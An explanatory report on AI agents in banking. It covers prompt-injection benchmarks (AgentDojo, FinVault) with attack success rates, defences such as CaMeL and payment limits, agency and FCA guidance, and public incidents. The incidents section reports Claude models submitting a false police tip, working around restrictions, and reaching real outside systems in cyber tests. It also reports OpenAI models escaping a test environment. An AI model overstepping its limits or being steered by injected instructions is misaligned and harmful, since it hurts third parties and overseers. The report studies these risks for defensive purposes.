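David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully fix prompt injection. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. A timber merchant can't start a payment from the furniture maker's account, but the payables agent can propose one. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He suggests that if a firm can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

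### AgentDojo's simulated bank

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in four simulated workspaces: an office, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. In the bank, an agent has 11 tools for work such as making payments and reading statements. There are 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and nine attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

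Debenedetti and colleagues paired every task with every attacker goal, which gives 144 tests in the bank and 629 across the four workspaces. In each test, they hid the instructions where an outsider could plausibly have put them and where the agent would look during its task. Ordinary software then checks the simulated accounts for changes. They avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might mislead the judge too.

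AgentDojo has three measures. The results in the last column are invented to show how they fit together.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | User tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Utility under attack | Tests in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects | 90 of 144 (62.5%) |
| Targeted attack success rate | Tests in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal | 18 of 144 (12.5%) |

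In the other 36 tests, neither the user nor the attacker got what they wanted. The agent might have left the bill unpaid, for instance. These cases matter to a bank because an attacker who can stop payments can still disrupt a business. The first measure matters because an agent that did nothing would have a perfect attack success rate of zero.

In 2024 the best models completed less than 66% of the tasks when not under attack. Most models' completion rates fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of tests, and adding a separate attack detector cut this to 8%. Attacks rarely succeeded when the attacker's goal was unusually sensitive, such as obtaining an authentication code.

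More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even after accepting them. Researchers therefore need to know whether an agent resisted an attack or was unable to complete it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes one check, which is to give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. It also reports that the benchmark has grown to more than 900 pairs of tasks and goals.

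A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer tasks in which the agent has to revise its plan as it works. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that AgentDyn also includes helpful instructions from third parties. These are common in real work. For example, an invoice may ask the customer to quote a reference number, which an agent that ignored every request in a document would leave out. A defence can therefore score very well on a simpler benchmark and still make an agent less useful.

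### Results for models released in 2026

Developers now report injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. The table draws on accounts of these cards from VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) for the other Claude models, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model and date of results | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
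|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Same, without extra safeguards | Same | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Same, with extra safeguards | Same | Up to 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
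| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Instructions hidden in material the agent reads | Average over attempts | 3.77% |

An agent's resistance to prompt injection can depend more on the setting than on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding environment but often failed when it worked through a screen, as a person does. If an old payment portal has no API, a bank might have an agent use it through the screen to save the cost of building one. But the bank shouldn't assume that a model that resisted attacks in coding tests will also resist them in the portal.

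Attack success rates from different tests are also hard to compare. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate in coding than the older Opus 4.6, most likely because the tests were different. A bank should check whether a percentage counts single attempts or scenarios in which at least one of many attempts succeeded. For Opus 4.6 on the screen, the rate is 17.8% by the first measure and 78.6% by the second.

OpenAI's other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, had rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. TechRepublic also reports a rate of about 0.05% for Sol, but this covers direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The relevant figure for an agent that reads strangers' invoices is about 75 times higher. None of these percentages is the probability of a breach at a real firm, which also depends on how often criminals try and what the agent can do.

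Newer models generally do better on the same tests. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than Sonnet 4.6. These results suggest that the 2024 pattern, in which more capable models were easier to attack, no longer holds in general.

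### Benchmarks built for finance

A general benchmark can test whether an agent sends money to the wrong account, but usually not whether it approves a loan against the lender's rules. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 31 simulated scenarios in lending, insurance, securities, payments, money-laundering control and risk management. Each has a database that the agent can change, along with permission checks, compliance rules and an audit log. An attack counts as successful only if it produces a prohibited change or outcome in the simulated business.

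The scenarios contain 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations. About a third would lead the agent to break a compliance rule, and 28% would lead it to approve something fraudulent. Others would expose customer data or hide a violation from the log. Yang and colleagues tried eight attack techniques on each weakness, a total of 856 attacks, and added 107 legitimate requests to check for false alarms. They tested ten models, including the six below.

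| Model | Attack success in payments | Attack success overall | Weaknesses exploited by at least one technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 41.1% | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.8% | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 21.4% | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.9% | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.9% | 6.7% | 26.2% |

Haiku has the lowest overall rate, but attackers could exploit more weaknesses in Haiku than in Sonnet. A bank that expects determined attackers should give more weight to the last column, because an attacker needs only one technique that works.

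Yang and colleagues say insurance is especially vulnerable because its decisions involve more discretion. This explanation fits the results for Qwen3-Max, where 65.2% of insurance attacks succeeded, but not those for both Claude models, which resisted attacks better in insurance than overall.

These rates are not directly comparable with AgentDojo's because only a quarter of FinVault's attacks are classed as prompt injection. Half try to persuade the model to ignore its safety rules, and the rest impersonate someone in authority or apply emotional pressure. FinVault is therefore at least as informative about dishonest customers as about poisoned documents. The models are also at least about a year old, so the ranking may be out of date.

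*FinHarness* (2026) uses FinVault to evaluate a layer of safety software for financial agents. Its main test runs 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests once each, with an agent that uses GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A supplementary test on general financial tasks has only 27 attacks.

Samples this small can't establish that an attack success rate is very low. Suppose a defence blocked all 107 attacks. If they were a random sample of the attacks a bank might face, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.8%, at the 95% confidence level. With only 27 attacks, all blocked, it could be more than 10%. For evidence of a rate below 0.1%, a bank would need about 3,000 attacks with no successes.

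### Why a low success rate may not be enough

Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of success. If p is that chance, N is the number of attacks the agent reads and the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Cutting the success rate per attack to 0.1% would still leave a chance of about 39%. To reduce the overall chance to 1%, the bank would need to cut the success rate per attack to about 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

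In the earlier staffing example, the payables agent handles 50,000 invoices a day for 2,000 businesses. If one invoice in 10,000 carried an attack, the agent would read five attacks a day, or 500 in 100 days. At a 1% success rate, the bank could expect about five of those 500 to succeed.

Real attacks are not independent. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding within eight attempts. In the test, reaching 79% took about 200 attempts. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack, while almost every attempt failed in others. FinVault's results follow the same pattern. If eight techniques each had an independent 7.4% chance of success, attackers would have exploited about 46% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's weaknesses, but they exploited 21%.

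Dependence between attacks can also make it more likely that many succeed at once. Suppose one attack text in 100 always works on a particular model and the other 99 never do. If a criminal picks one text at random and sends it to 500 customers, there is a 99% chance that every attack fails and a 1% chance that all 500 succeed. The average is still five successes, but the bank now faces a small risk of large losses in a single day. Other banks that rent the same model could suffer such losses on the same day.

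The outcome of one attack also affects the next, because criminals can change their approach after a failure and a bank can block a sender or suspend the agent after noticing a success. The formula can therefore show that 1% is not negligible, but it can't predict when a particular bank will suffer its first loss.

### What the defences guarantee and cost

Published defences either make an attack less likely to succeed or limit what a successful attack can do.

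| Defence | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to give priority to genuine instructions | Nothing, though it lowers the success rate | The bank depends on the developer and must retest each new model |
| Filters that look for injections | Nothing, though they lower the success rate | False alarms and extra processing |
| Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions | Documents can't add or change steps, if the surrounding software works correctly | Less flexibility and more work to write rules |
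| Limits on tools and amounts | A maximum loss, if software outside the model enforces the limits | Some legitimate payments have to wait |

#### Training and filters

These defences are the easiest to adopt because they don't require changes to the agent's design. David C describes methods that train models to favour instructions over data, or that mark outside material more clearly. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword a request endlessly, and of any product whose seller promises to "stop" prompt injection.

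More sophisticated filters use a second language model. Yang and colleagues tested three such models and found a severe trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. If a bank's filter wrongly flagged 1% of the payables agent's invoices, staff would have to review about 500 false alarms a day. At five minutes per alarm and six hours of concentrated work per person per day, this would take seven people. Even if the filter caught four of the five real attacks, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be genuine.

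Defences of this kind have generally done worse against attackers who adapt to them. A bank can reasonably use them to reduce the number of attacks that reach its other controls, but shouldn't make them its only protection for an agent that can move money.

#### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

David C describes a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and other researchers at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through system design. Their system, CaMeL, divides an agent's work between two language models and ordinary software.

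For the payables agent, one model would receive the bookkeeper's request but not the invoice. It would write a short program to read the invoice, look up the supplier, check the limit and propose a payment. A second model, with no tools, would read the invoice and return the amount, due date and account number. Ordinary software would run the program, track where each value came from and apply the bank's rules. One rule might be that the account number in a payment must come from the supplier register.

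An instruction hidden in the invoice could not add a payment, because the steps were fixed before either model processed the invoice. This is a stronger guarantee than a low success rate in a test, since it doesn't depend on the second model detecting the attack. The American lender that strips free text from applications before its agents process them relies on a similar principle.

The guarantee covers the choice of actions but not the accuracy of the information. A merchant could still inflate the bill, and a hidden instruction could cause the second model to report the wrong amount. The bank would have to compare the amount with a purchase order or have a person check it.

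A fixed program also works poorly when the right next step depends on what a document contains. If an invoice refers to a credit note, a flexible agent could find it, while CaMeL could do so only if its program already allowed for that step. Suppliers' bills follow a routine, so this limitation might matter little to the bank. It would matter more for an agent investigating money laundering, which may need to change its plan after each document.

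#### Limits on tools and amounts

A limit can protect the bank even after an injection has completely misled the model. David C recommends concentrating on such safeguards, provided they don't rely on a language model. He advises firms planning them to assume that an attacker could do anything the agent can do with its tools.

If each successful attack can cost at most L, the expected loss from N attacks is no more than:

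N × p × L

With 500 attacks, a 1% success rate and a £10,000 limit, the average loss is at most £50,000. Lowering the limit to £1,000 would reduce this to £5,000, as would cutting the success rate to 0.1%. The bank can change the limit itself, but it may have to wait for a better model. Unlike the chance of at least one success, the average loss doesn't depend on whether the attacks are independent.

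However, the limit has to apply to the total paid. If the bank limits each payment to £10,000 but sets no daily limit, one injection could lead the agent to make several payments. Restricting payments to approved suppliers would reduce the risk further, as long as the agent can't edit the list. The bank could enforce all these limits at a runtime checkpoint like Singapore's.

David C also passes on a rule from a public discussion between two developers that when a language model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A merchant has no right to pay itself from the furniture maker's account, so under this rule an agent that has just read the merchant's invoice shouldn't be able to make the payment. It could still draft one for the bookkeeper to approve. Taken literally, the rule excludes fully automatic payment by any agent that reads invoices,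 unless separate software decides whether to pay.

### What official bodies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) is joint advice from six security agencies, including the NCSC, in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

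The agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent that has wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Software should check those permissions at every action, since a check at start-up may be out of date. Agents shouldn't be able to write to their own logs. For high-stakes actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents and a person. The agents' approval may add little if they all tend to miss the same problems.

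A literal reading of the limit to low-risk tasks would exclude an agent that pays suppliers by itself. The Financial Stability Board and Singapore's supervisor, however, both allow for agents that make payments under suitable controls. A bank could reconcile the two positions by letting the agent prepare payments while a person or separate software authorises them.

David C adds that firms should log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. Failed tool calls are especially worth watching because attackers often need several attempts, and the failures may come before any loss.

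The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far produced more groundwork than finished advice on agents. In January, NIST (2026) asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents. In June, it announced a mathematical proof that, in its view, supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems' security. That view fits the evidence from injection tests, since a result for one model may not apply to its replacement.

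On 9 November, NIST released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, focused on agents, with corresponding defences. Comments are open until 18 December. The classification should give banks and their suppliers a common vocabulary, but it doesn't specify which controls a bank should install. NIST plans more practical guidance in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAIS)*, which would adapt its existing catalogue of security controls. In October, the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents were still only proposed use cases.

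## Public incidents involving agents and their access

Benchmarks test attacks that researchers have anticipated. Real incidents also have other causes, and the controls that help depend on the cause. In some incidents, an attacker steals an agent's credentials and doesn't need to manipulate the model. In others, there is no attacker, and an agent does something its operator didn't intend.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Controls that help | A control that would do little |
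|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | An attacker uses the agent's access directly | Narrow permissions, quick revocation, alerts for unusual activity | Training the model to resist injections |
| Manipulated input | The agent follows an attacker's instructions | Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions; payment limits outside the model | Replacing the agent's keys regularly |
| Exceeding instructions | The agent does something unintended, with nobody attacking | A precise mandate, a checkpoint before each action, a way to stop the agent | Filters that look for injections |

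Most of the well-documented incidents happened outside finance. American banks have reported problems with customers' agents, but the public evidence about them is thin.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. These connections used OAuth tokens, which are digital keys that let one program access another without a password.

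*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the incident, reports that an attacker used stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems, and Google believes this was the main purpose of the theft. A password that someone had typed into a support request could therefore have led to a second break-in.

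The attack had begun months earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company as saying that someone had access to its account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June. The attacker later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

Companies had let Drift read their customer records, and the attacker took over that access. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone manipulated Drift's language model. A bank could lose data this way even if the agent it rents resists every prompt injection.

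Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Larsen and colleagues don't explain how anyone first noticed the theft. They report that the attacker deleted the export jobs but that the logs survived. Companies could use the logs to look up the queries made through Drift's connection, and Google published network addresses to help them recognise the attacker's requests. The logs' survival supports the security agencies' advice that agents shouldn't be able to write to their own logs.

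Salesloft initially indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised all Drift customers to treat every connected token as potentially compromised. Narrow permissions limited the damage, because the email tokens worked only for accounts set up to use Drift and could not open other accounts at the same company.

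Making tokens expire quickly would have given limited protection. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker also stole refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access when the old access expires. Accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers might have worked better. Most of the addresses on Google's list belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so this rule could have blocked many of the requests.

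### Two prompts and a trading agent's wallet

AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, is closer to the payables agent because it controlled money. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that AIXBT sent an attacker about 55 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, on 18 March 2025. The ether was real, although it came from a "simulation wallet" that AIXBT used to build model portfolios.

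The attacker had gained access to the agent's dashboard. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* puts the alleged break-in at 2:00 a.m. UTC and describes two fraudulent prompts that the attacker queued for the agent. The maintainer, known as 0rxbt, called the incident a "dashboard access hack" and said the losses were "not a result of agent manipulation".

The maintainer may have meant only that nobody had tricked AIXBT with a public message, since the agent apparently did send the money because of the fraudulent prompts. The attacker used a channel that the agent treated as trusted, so a filter on messages from strangers would probably not have helped. The incident involved both unauthorised access and manipulated input. Better login security could have kept the attacker out, and a payment limit could have reduced the loss.

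Separate software could have required a second person to approve any transfer above one ether. If each prompt triggered one transfer, the attacker could then have taken at most two ether without approval, worth about $3,800 at the price implied by the database's figures. The limit would have to be outside the dashboard, because the attacker could have raised one set inside it.

Ethereum's public ledger records the transfers but not how someone got into the dashboard. The team paused the dashboard and moved its keys. The Block noted that there was no detailed technical explanation at the time and raised the possibility of a scam.

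Later summaries add little certainty. The AI Incident Database qualifies its main claims with words such as "allegedly". OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, attributes the transfer to malicious prompts. Researchers might therefore classify the incident as manipulated input if they rely on that entry, or as unauthorised access if they rely on the maintainer's account.

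### Anthropic's models on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents that occurred during tests and internal use of its Claude models, none of which involved an attacker. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching webpages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It didn't name the affected organisations, partly at their request.

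On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. Claude submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the killer. The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the department involved.

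Anthropic's instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. The incident was therefore partly a failure of the mandate. A list of permitted actions, such as reading pages and following links, would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, particularly if software had enforced it.

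According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police learned of it from Anthropic nine days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

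Anthropic could recover what it had told Claude and what Claude wrote, and the police could confirm the submission from their own records. The log was complete, but its use was limited because nobody read it for ten weeks.

Anthropic had trouble finding incidents in its own records. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic had asked the models to break into fictional targets and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

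In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The transcripts let investigators follow what the models did and what they wrote about it. An older model recognised that its target was real but continued, while the newest of the three stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's account of what the models believed depends partly on their written reasoning, which may not reflect their actual reasoning, but the record of their actions doesn't rely on it.

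Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's initial search overlooked a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further cases of similar or worse severity. A bank with a full audit trail would also need a way to search it, and some assurance that the search covered every agent.

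All of these incidents happened outside finance, and the models in the cybersecurity tests ran without the usual safeguards against misuse. The incidents are still relevant to banks because of the behaviour that Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, if the payables agent had a £12,000 invoice and a £10,000 limit, it might propose two payments of £6,000. A checkpoint applied to each payment separately would allow both, so the bank would also need to check the total paid on each invoice.

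Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a runtime checkpoint that the company has since added. A classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This might have stopped the cybersecurity incidents, but it might not have stopped the false tip, which came from an ordinary form on a website that Claude was supposed to visit. Bot Mutiny reports that after finding that and similar cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable.

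### Unvetted agents in American bank accounts

The most relevant incidents at banks in 2026 involve agents that the banks didn't choose. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that major American banks have detected unauthorised agents operating in customers' accounts. Customers had generally given the agents their usernames and passwords, which most banks' rules forbid. With these, an agent may be able to move money as well as read balances.

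Some agents also contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Bank executives called the situation horrifying. The main claims come from anonymous sources, and the article gives no figures for losses or accounts. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although sources said it had begun blocking third-party agents. Both statements could be true if the bank was blocking agents that customers had willingly given access.

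These cases are hard to classify as credential theft because many customers shared their passwords voluntarily, as Mills told CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. The bank's records also may not show what caused a particular action. If a log shows a correct password followed by a $900 transfer, the customer might have asked for the transfer, the agent might have misunderstood a request, or a thief might have been using the account. Mills reports that many banks can't tell whether an agent's activity follows its user's wishes. The customer's request is probably in the agent supplier's records, which the bank may have no right to see.

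Several banks are restricting outside agents, and most have allowed or are moving towards read-only access. Read-only access would prevent unwanted payments but not the exposure of customers' data, and the Drift attacker did a great deal of harm just by reading records.

### Why the incidents don't give a rate

A documented incident can show that a failure is possible and help identify which control might have stopped it. Many such failures never become public, so documented incidents can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

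The Hacker News reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations potentially affected in the Drift case, but only 22 companies, about 3%, had confirmed by September that they were. The others may have escaped harm, chosen not to disclose it or not yet discovered it. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft was still withholding key details and hadn't explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account.

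Disclosing an incident can bring lawsuits, worry customers and draw attention to weaknesses, so firms have reasons to stay silent. DORA requires EU banks to report major incidents to supervisors rather than the public. Cryptocurrency thefts are easier to see because the transfers are on a public ledger. Anthropic appears often in this section because it searched its records and published the results, and its frequent appearance is not evidence that its models misbehave more than other companies' models.

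None of these incidents clearly began with an instruction hidden in a document, the kind of attack AgentDojo tests. Such attacks may still be rare, or victims may not recognise them. If an instruction hidden in an invoice caused the payables agent to pay the wrong account, the furniture maker might report it as ordinary invoice fraud.

Anthropic's July review is unusual because it reports the total number of runs as well as the failures. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate isn't an estimate for a bank's agents, because the models were told to break into systems and the incidents depended on a configuration error. Banks would have to publish how many actions their agents attempted, how many went wrong and how many a checkpoint stopped in time to produce a useful rate.

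## Customers' own agents: the UK's Mills Review, payment mandates and agent identity

The American banks that found outside agents in customers' accounts often couldn't tell whether those agents were following their users' wishes. Chia Der Jiun, managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), described the same problem on 19 November 2026 in a speech titled *Advancing the Future of Finance* (Chia, 2026). *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports his argument that a bank doesn't know whether the customer has fully authorised an agent or whether the agent is keeping to its instructions. Chia also asked who is responsible if an agent makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions.

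A bank can test an agent it has chosen and put a checkpoint like SAFR's in front of it. But Tan (2026) reports in *MAS to develop ‘Know Your Agent’ protocol for customer agents* that many financial institutions have not yet set terms or channels for customers' agents.

### Why sharing a password is risky

Chia advised consumers not to give agents their login details, because there are too few safeguards to ensure that agents act safely and follow instructions. A password also gives an agent far more access than most tasks require. Suppose the nurse from the earlier examples wants an agent to tell her every Friday how much she has spent on food. With her password, the agent might also be able to make payments or apply for an overdraft. She couldn't restrict it to one account, and she would have to change the password to end its access.

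Open banking already gives Britain a safer channel for some of this. A customer can let an authorised firm read an account or start a payment without sharing a password. Her consent covers a limited purpose and period, and she can withdraw it. But she has to click "approve", which doesn't suit an agent that may act days later while she is at work.

### What the Mills Review found

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published on 6 July, describes many gaps, including that limit of open banking. The FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond, and he received 140 written submissions.

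The Mills Review classifies uses of AI by the person's role. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator works alongside it. At the level called "consultant", the person gets recommendations from the AI but makes the decision. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer sets limits and watches while the AI acts. The nurse would be an observer if an agent moved her savings whenever it found a better rate.

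Mills concludes that Britain's rules on accountability and consumer protection work well at the first three levels, become harder to apply when people only approve, and come under real pressure when they only observe. He also warns of risks that no single firm can see. If a popular agent managed £5,000 for each of a million savers and moved it all to the same account, other banks would lose £5 billion in deposits at once.

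His seven recommendations ask the FCA to consider:

1. reviewing, within three to six months, whether general-purpose AI tools that influence financial decisions should come under its rules
2. coordinating more closely with other authorities on risks that spread between firms
3. monitoring the move to more autonomous AI and clarifying how existing rules apply
4. expanding its AI Lab so that it can assess models itself
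5. leading work on how to identify agents, authorise them and hold someone accountable for them
6. using AI in its own supervision, with people still making the key decisions
7. developing a public-interest AI service to help people manage their money

The fifth matters most for customers' agents. Mills prefers to develop the standards through open finance, which would extend the data sharing of open banking to products such as savings, pensions and insurance. He admits open finance may mature more slowly than agents. His other main option is a separate protocol for agents, and he suggests the FCA could pursue both.

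An annex lists six things that agents would need before they could safely handle people's finances.

| Building block | The gap that Mills identifies |
|---|---|
| Data | A person's financial records sit with many firms, and no universal product catalogue exists in a form that software can read |
| Identity | Britain has no register of agents' operators, so a bank can't tell a genuine agent from an impersonator |
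| Authorisation | Customers have no standard way to delegate a range of financial actions, with clear limits |
| Payments | The rules assume that a person approves each payment |
| Liability | Responsibility is hard to assign when another company's agent causes a loss |
| Supervision and audit | Regulators may see only what payment schemes and platforms choose to disclose |

These gaps reinforce one another. For example, a bank that can't tell who would bear a loss will probably ask the customer to confirm every step. The agent then saves the customer little effort, even if the other parts work well.

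Some countries are further along with agent payments. Mills cites a figure of 120 million agent-initiated transactions on Alipay, the Chinese payment service, in one week of February 2026. This shows that agents can make payments at scale, but not how many payments were mistaken or disputed.

### What consumers would accept

For the review, Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 British bank customers online in April 2026. Of those who did at least one personal finance activity, such as budgeting or paying bills, 16% used AI to help. Most of them used it to explain, summarise or compare.

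One in five of all respondents said they were likely to use AI that acts by itself within goals they had set. Mills presents this as evidence that demand for delegation is emerging. The evidence is fairly weak because respondents were reacting to descriptions of future services, with no money at stake. Only 13% would give AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, which such a service would probably need, and 24% said nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services.

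Two-thirds of respondents worried about a lack of protection after a mistake. When Yonder asked what would make them more willing to use AI, the most common answer was clear protections (32%). Yet only 40% knew they would have no formal route to redress after following financial advice from a general-purpose AI service. The rest either didn't know or believed protections existed.

### Responsibility without AI-specific rules

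The FCA has long said it will not write special rules for AI, and it relies mainly on two existing regimes. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes offering fair value, helping customers understand what they are buying and supporting them afterwards. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm. Each executive has a written statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches.

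Suppose the nurse's bank offers a savings agent, and the agent moves £6,000 of her money into an account that pays more interest but locks the money up for a year. She had wanted the money for a car in March. Under the Consumer Duty, the bank would need to show that it had designed the agent for customers like her and helped her understand that the agent could lock up her savings. The responsible executive would need to show that they had taken reasonable steps, such as testing the agent and limiting which accounts it could use.

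Neither regime prescribes an audit trail of tool calls, but without one the bank would struggle to show whether the agent ignored her plans for the car or never received them. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the system. The FCA expects them to understand how much autonomy the system has and which controls it needs, including in stressful conditions.

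Firms mostly support this approach but say they don't know what it requires of them. TheCityUK, a trade body, told the review that its members wanted clarity on how both regimes apply when a service depends on a long supply chain and unregulated technology companies. Some members wanted non-binding examples, while others wanted the FCA to give clarification only where it could define a problem and show evidence of it.

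The complaint has merit because an executive can't easily take reasonable steps to control a model whose supplier won't disclose how it works. On explanations, Mills acknowledges that a single consent may not be enough when an agent then makes thousands of small decisions. The nurse might want to hear about the year-long lock but not about every interest rate the agent checked, and the Consumer Duty doesn't specify which of these details customers should be told.

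Parliament's Treasury Committee shared the concern and urged the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on senior managers' accountability for harm caused through AI (Freshfields, 2026). In July, A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* still listed a promised publication on good and poor practice as due later in the year.

The FCA published *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026) on 19 October and updated it on 1 December. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which reproduces an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the FCA publication's three subjects as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA, in its discussion of good and poor practice, also said agents need clear limits to protect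 consumers.

On 24 November the FCA added a page on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026). The FCA expects firms to prepare for customers' agents by working out how to recognise one, what the customer has consented to and how she can get help if something goes wrong. Albu reports that firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on. Because each bank decides whether to accept these payments, the nurse's agent might work with one of her accounts and not another.

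Examples are most useful to firms whose agents resemble the ones described, and less useful for new arrangements, such as a customer's agent negotiating with a bank's agent. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers, which suggests that it considers the questions still open.

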